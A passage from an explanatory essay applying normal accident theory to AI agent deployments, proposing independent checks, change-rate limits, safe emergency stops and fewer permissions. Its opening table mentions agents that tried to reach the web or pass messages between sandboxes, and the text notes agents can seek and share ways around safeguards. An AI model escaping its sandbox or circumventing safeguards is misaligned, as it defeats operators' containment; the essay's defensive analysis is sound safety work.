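| Claude's open connection | Partly | Hours | Try to load a web page |
| OpenAI's agents | Yes | More than two days | Try to pass a message between two sandboxes |

Minot and the open connection fit the theory badly because they had simple causes that ordinary discipline could have caught. Knight Capital fits best, since an old function, a reused flag and one missed server combined while the market was open. PocketOS lost its data too quickly for anyone to react, but its main problem was a token that could do more than its owner knew. At OpenAI the interaction was surprising, but there was time to stop it.

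Before an accident, an operator has a very long list of possible checks, and the right one is easy to name only afterward. For example, 1,200 agents form 719,400 possible pairs, and nobody can test every pair for a connection. But if the sandboxes are identical, testing one pair through each shared service covers the obvious routes. A simpler design therefore makes testing much easier, as Leveson would expect.

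Unlike the parts Perrow had in mind, AI agents can also look for ways around a safeguard and share what they find. Unforeseen interactions should therefore matter more as companies run more agents together, even if most failures so far have had simpler causes.

### What would count against the theory

Perrow's theory can seem impossible to disprove, because any accident counts as confirmation and a long safe period can be taken to mean only that the accident has not happened yet. A fair test would have to classify systems before anyone knew their accident records. Researchers could rate several hundred AI deployments for complexity and coupling, based on their actual designs, and group them by how much damage each could do. They would then count serious incidents over the next few years.

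If complex, tightly coupled deployments had no more incidents than simple, loosely coupled ones of similar danger, or if extra safeguards reduced accidents as much in the complex ones as in the simple ones, that would be strong evidence against Perrow's theory. The case for ordinary discipline would be weaker if operators with accurate inventories, tested sandboxes and working locks still had serious accidents about as often as careless operators. Nobody has made these comparisons for AI, and they would require companies to report their near misses.

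### Designing for checks that fail together

Suppose a retailer plans five checks on its maintenance agent's deletions. The agent, two more copies of the same model, and two engineers each review the request. If all five rely on the agent's description and the agent has mistaken the live database for a test copy, all five may approve the deletion.

Two different checks would probably do better. The release program would supply its own facts about the database, and an engineer would decide from those facts before reading the agent's explanation. The company should make one named engineer responsible for the decision and make clear that nobody later in the process will catch a mistake. For the most dangerous deletions, a second engineer may still help if the two decide separately. Airlines take a similar precaution with two-engined aircraft used for long ocean flights. When both engines need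 the same maintenance job, a different person must do it on each one.

An hourly limit on changes also loosens the coupling. If the agent can change only 200 records an hour and somebody checks its work every morning, a mistake can affect about 4,800 records before anyone looks. Without the limit, it could affect all 2.1 million. Giving each group of agents its own package service would keep a problem in one group from spreading to the rest.

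The rule that anyone may disconnect an agent in an emergency resembles the junior sailor's power to stop flights. Leveson and colleagues point out that the sailor's power works at sea because calling off a landing there is nearly always safe. At a busy airport, a pilot who calls off a landing may fly into the path of another aircraft. An operator therefore has to arrange in advance for an agent to be stopped safely. For example, if the support agent is the only thing watching for urgent tickets, a person has to take over as soon as somebody switches it off.

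Removing a capability helps most, because it works even if every check shares the same weakness. If all 40 of the retailer's agents can delete customer records and only two need to, taking the permission away from the other 38 reduces the number of agents that could make such a mistake by 95%. Some staff will have to wait for one of the two remaining agents, but that is a minor inconvenience compared with losing records that the company may not be able to replace.
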